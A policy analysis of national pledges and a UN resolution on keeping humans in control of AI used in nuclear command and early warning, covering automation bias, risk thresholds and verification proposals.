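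These wordings cover different steps from warning to launch. Suppose the United States let a program assess radar tracks and report an attack to the president without review by an officer. If the president then ordered retaliation and crews carried it out, people would have made and executed the decision. That would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement and the quoted clause of the American law, but it would break the 2022 pledge, which also covers informing the decision.

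If officers checked the warning but software sent the order and fired the missiles after the president approved, the Biden–Xi statement would still allow it, while the other two commitments probably would not. The 2022 pledge is therefore the strongest, though much depends on how "critical" is interpreted. A government could argue that filtering sunlight out of satellite data is routine, even though a mistake in that filtering nearly caused a crisis in 1983.

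The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* notes that the two presidents' statement is not binding and that a formal agreement would have to define autonomy. Section 1638 is law, but it is worded as a statement of what AI "should not" do, which gives a court little to enforce. Members of Congress can make more use of it by citing it when they question a commander or refuse to fund a program.

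The Trump administration kept the American commitment. In its May 2026 report to the NPT review conference, it promised that a human would stay in the loop "in all cases", both in preparing the information for a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons and in carrying out that decision.

The understanding with China is less settled. In May, CNAS (2026) reported that China had raised AI as a subject for cooperation the previous October, but that no further discussions had followed. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). On 20 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions"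 (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The new understanding overlaps with the old one because a nuclear launch is a major military action. But Bessent described the new understanding in a television interview, and his quoted remarks do not mention nuclear weapons. Human involvement is also a weaker condition than human control, since one officer pressing a button would count as involvement.

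The United States included another nuclear clause in its February 2023 declaration on the military use of AI, but officials removed it that November. Citing confidential American sources, Saltini (2025) reports in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* that they did so because some countries considering joining feared the clause would seem to legitimise nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has not rescinded the rest of the declaration but appears to pay it little attention, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

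### Russia's objection to vague terms

Russia stated its position alone, in a December 2024 comment to the United Nations. It called human control over AI-enabled weapons an important constraint and said that the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. But it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" in international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them.

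The complaint that "meaningful" control is vague is reasonable. If one government takes it to require an officer who studies the sensor data, and another an officer who turns a key, neither can show that the other has broken a promise. Agreeing on definitions would solve this, but Russia's own language is no more precise. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that people have a "decisive role" in nuclear matters and that the country's top leaders keep strict oversight.

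This wording is loose enough to permit the automatic mode that Khalin described for Perimeter. If Russia's leaders switched this mode on in a crisis and it later launched missiles without an officer's decision, they could say they had already exercised their judgment. Lowther and McGiffin defended their American proposal in the same way. The American report of May 2026 leaves less room for this argument because it requires a human in the loop for executing the decision as well. The Pentagon distinguishes this from a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it.

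China and India have also made general statements. In a November 2025 white paper, China said that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control.

### The vote at the United Nations

Mexico proposed *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) in autumn 2025, and the UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding.

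United Nations members voted 118 to 9 for the resolution, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. The committee vote on 6 November had been 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* does not list the Central African Republic among those eight opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, which did not vote against it, must have abstained.

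The text takes note of promises made by three of the countries that voted against it, citing the Biden–Xi statement and the French and British pledge of 2022.

The resolution's scope may explain some of this opposition. It covers whole command systems, whereas the governments' own pledges cover decisions or "critical" actions. Much of nuclear command already runs without a person completing each step, so governments may have feared that critics would call ordinary automation a violation. Russia's complaint about vague terms also applies, because the resolution does not define "human control and oversight".

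The United States and Russia also opposed a wider resolution on military AI, which the committee approved the same day by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The nuclear powers were more willing to state their positions in their own words. Saltini found in early 2025 that there had been no significant discussion of AI and nuclear weapons at NPT meetings. At the 2026 review conference in New York, the American and Russian reports both addressed human control, and France's cited the 2022 pledge. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), written during the conference, refers to reports of an emerging consensus there. Any such consensus left the details unsettled. In July the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions or limits, and no active discussions among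 the major nuclear powers about how to enforce the principle.

Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026). They announced no new arms-control agreement.

### What a human can approve

A government could keep any of these pledges and still start a nuclear war by mistake. In a hypothetical case, one program discards sensor readings it classifies as irrelevant, and another matches the remaining satellite reports with radar tracks. A language model summarises the result, and a planning program lists four responses for the president, who has ten minutes to decide and chooses one. If officers approved each step, the government may have kept even the 2022 pledge, although none of the officers saw the original data or had time to question the summary.

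The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of such menus, which commanders under pressure may receive from an algorithm.

The quality of the human check matters far more than its existence. In the earlier false-alarm example, a single sensor produced 990 real alarms and 99,999 false ones. Suppose two warning centres each have an officer who reviews these alarms. If the officer at the first has independent data and rejects 99 per cent of the false alarms and none of the real ones, about half of the alarms passed to superiors are real. If the officer at the second mostly trusts the screen and rejects only 10 per cent of the false alarms, about 1 per cent are real.

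Three weeks after the Biden–Xi meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that governments need to do more than keep a person in the process. Some of the danger lies outside nuclear command. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that if the Pentagon joins its nuclear and conventional command systems, badly configured software meant for conventional operations could cause accidental nuclear use. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, also count non-nuclear weapons with AI among the sources of nuclear risk. A pledge about nuclear decisions does not restrict those weapons.

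New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues instead that software could improve the human decision. A president with only minutes to decide can consider very little today, and a program could estimate the military effects and civilian deaths from each option. This is a good reason not to ban decision support, but the argument assumes that the attack is real. If the warning is false, a better comparison of ways to retaliate does not help, and it might distract the president from asking whether to retaliate at all.

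### Making control operational

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), published in Arms Control Today in November, calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. An operational safeguard has to be specific enough for an officer to know when someone has broken it. "Humans must control the decision" is too vague. Examples of sufficiently specific rules are that no attack report may reach the president until two types of sensor have confirmed it, and that an officer must examine the data from each sensor before seeing a program's conclusion.

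Such rules would delay a launch. If radar confirmation takes ten minutes, a government that accepted the first rule could not launch before then, and against a missile from a nearby submarine it might have to give up launch on warning entirely. Some governments would refuse the rules for that reason, which would at least show that they valued the ability to launch early more than the additional check.

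Saltini's framework could help decide which programs need strict rules. She assesses a model's technical qualities together with its place in or near the command system and the amount of human control and backup. For example, an image-recognition program that sometimes reports objects that are not there may do no harm in a training exercise, but in an early-warning centre with no other source of data it could produce a false report of attack. The same program is much safer if an officer can compare its output with the original images and a separate radar.

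Saltini's threshold is that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. No real system can guarantee "never", so governments would have to agree on how unlikely a catastrophe must be. Suppose a warning program raises a false alarm once in 100 days, the officer fails to catch one in 20 of these, and the backup sensor wrongly confirms one in 200 of those that remain. If the errors are independent, a false report gets through about once in 1,100 years. If the officer comes to trust the program and misses half of its false alarms, one gets through about every 110 years. Saltini wants researchers to quantify such risks but does not propose a number.

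The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* describes tests that could supply some of the figures. Testers would measure how often a model makes things up under realistic conditions, attack the system as a hacker might, and watch operators use it when tired, distracted or under pressure. In one possible test, 100 officers would each face a simulated false alarm without AI advice, and 100 similar officers would face the same alarm with an AI program wrongly confirming it. If 90 of the first group rejected the alarm but only 60 of the second did, automation bias would have caused about 30 additional errors.

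Under this proposal, several Pentagon offices, Strategic Command and the agency responsible for American warheads would write the framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply it. That AI office and the military research agency DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees modernisation of the arsenal. This would give the council members who know how AI fails. But Strategic Command wants to use AI, so it would be helping to judge its own purchases. Independent testers with the power to stop a project would be a stronger safeguard than more council members.

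Shakirov's proposals, in the European Leadership Network report, are more diplomatic. He suggests adding a section on AI to the glossary of nuclear terms that the five NPT nuclear powers share, which would partly answer Russia's objection. He also proposes "fear-mapping", in which governments list the accidents and attacks they fear, work out how each could happen and look for ways to prevent it. They would meet regularly, include AI developers, and borrow auditing methods from industries with more experience.

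He also asks whether governments could agree that some nuclear systems are off limits to cyberattack. American and Soviet arms-control treaties are a precedent, because each side promised not to interfere with the satellites and other equipment the other used to check compliance. Computer networks are harder to protect this way. A hacker who breaks in to read messages may have the same access as one who plans to disable the system, so the victim cannot easily tell spying from preparation for war. A detailed list of protected networks would also show an opponent where to look. Governments could instead name broad categories, such as early-warning ground stations and the networks that carry launch orders. Where those networks also serve conventional forces, keeping the promise in wartime would mean giving up some legitimate military targets.

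### What states could show one another

Inspectors cannot count software, satellites cannot photograph it, and technicians can replace it in minutes. Saltini acknowledges that there is no simple way to verify even a promise that humans will have the final say.

| Proposal | What another government could check | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shared glossary | Whether officials accept the same definitions | How any system works |
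| American risk assessment | Published methods and some results | Classified tests and failures |
| Saltini's thresholds | Whether a government has adopted one | Which programs exceed it |
| Operational safeguards | Procedures demonstrated in an exercise | Whether crews follow them in a crisis |
| Ban on certain cyberattacks | Intrusions found in its own networks | Undetected intrusions and, often, who was responsible |

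Showing the software itself would be a poor solution, because inspectors who could read a warning program could learn how to deceive it. A cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file, would avoid this. Changing one character of the file produces a different string, and nobody can feasibly work out the file from the string. A government could give a rival the hash of its warning software and, after an accident, show the file to a few agreed inspectors to prove that it had not altered the file since. But this would not prove that its computers had been running that file. Regular security updates would also change the hash, so a new hash would reveal very little.

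Procedures are easier to show. Foreign officers could visit a training centre and watch a crew respond to a simulated false alarm. They could see whether the crew had separate satellite and radar displays and could reject the program's conclusion. This would be weak evidence of compliance, because the host government might behave differently in a real command post, but it would give the visitors a better idea of what the host meant by human control than a sentence in a national report does.

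Physical measures offer the best chance of verification. China's practice of storing most of its warheads apart from its missiles protects against automatic launch better than any statement about AI. Other governments could partly confirm it, because moving many warheads to missile bases involves vehicles and people that satellites may detect. But Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to fire, and each would see ending that readiness as a major concession. China may also be moving away from separate storage as it prepares for launch on warning.

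### What an unverifiable pledge is worth

Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), recognises that limits on AI are hard to verify but sees value in limits that a government imposes on itself. A pledge can influence decisions within the country that makes it, even if rivals do not believe it. An officer asked to approve a system that fires without human action can point to stated policy, and a company has less reason to spend money designing one.

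Leaders also have their own reasons to keep this promise. AI Frontiers points out that under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", authority over nuclear use rests with the chairman of the Central Military Commission alone, who is unlikely to share it with a machine. Such a pledge can still matter even if it forbids something nobody intends to do, because intentions can change in a crisis, and abandoning a public promise would then be politically damaging.

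A government would gain little from secretly breaking a pledge of human control, at least by automating launch, because a system cannot deter an opponent who does not know about it. A government that built such a system for deterrence would probably announce it or at least hint at it.

The incentives are different for warning and decision support. A program that gives a leader two more minutes to decide, or finds an opponent's mobile launchers, is useful even if nobody else knows about it. Governments therefore have more reason to cheat on a promise about informing decisions, the part of the 2022 pledge that adds most to the others. Outsiders would also find this cheating the hardest to detect. A cautious planner in Moscow or Beijing will assume that American software does more than Washington admits, and will not reduce forces in response to an American promise.

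A communication channel avoids some of this difficulty because its users do not have to verify each other's software in advance. In May 2026 Chatham House suggested that the United States and China add emergencies caused by AI to their crisis communications and practise handling them. If a Chinese program wrongly reported an American launch, a Chinese officer could ask about it before anyone alerted Xi. The answer would be easier to believe if the two sides had already used the channel for minor incidents, such as a drone that strayed because of a software fault. In a severe crisis, though, the officer would have to consider that an American who blamed a computer error might be hiding a real attack.
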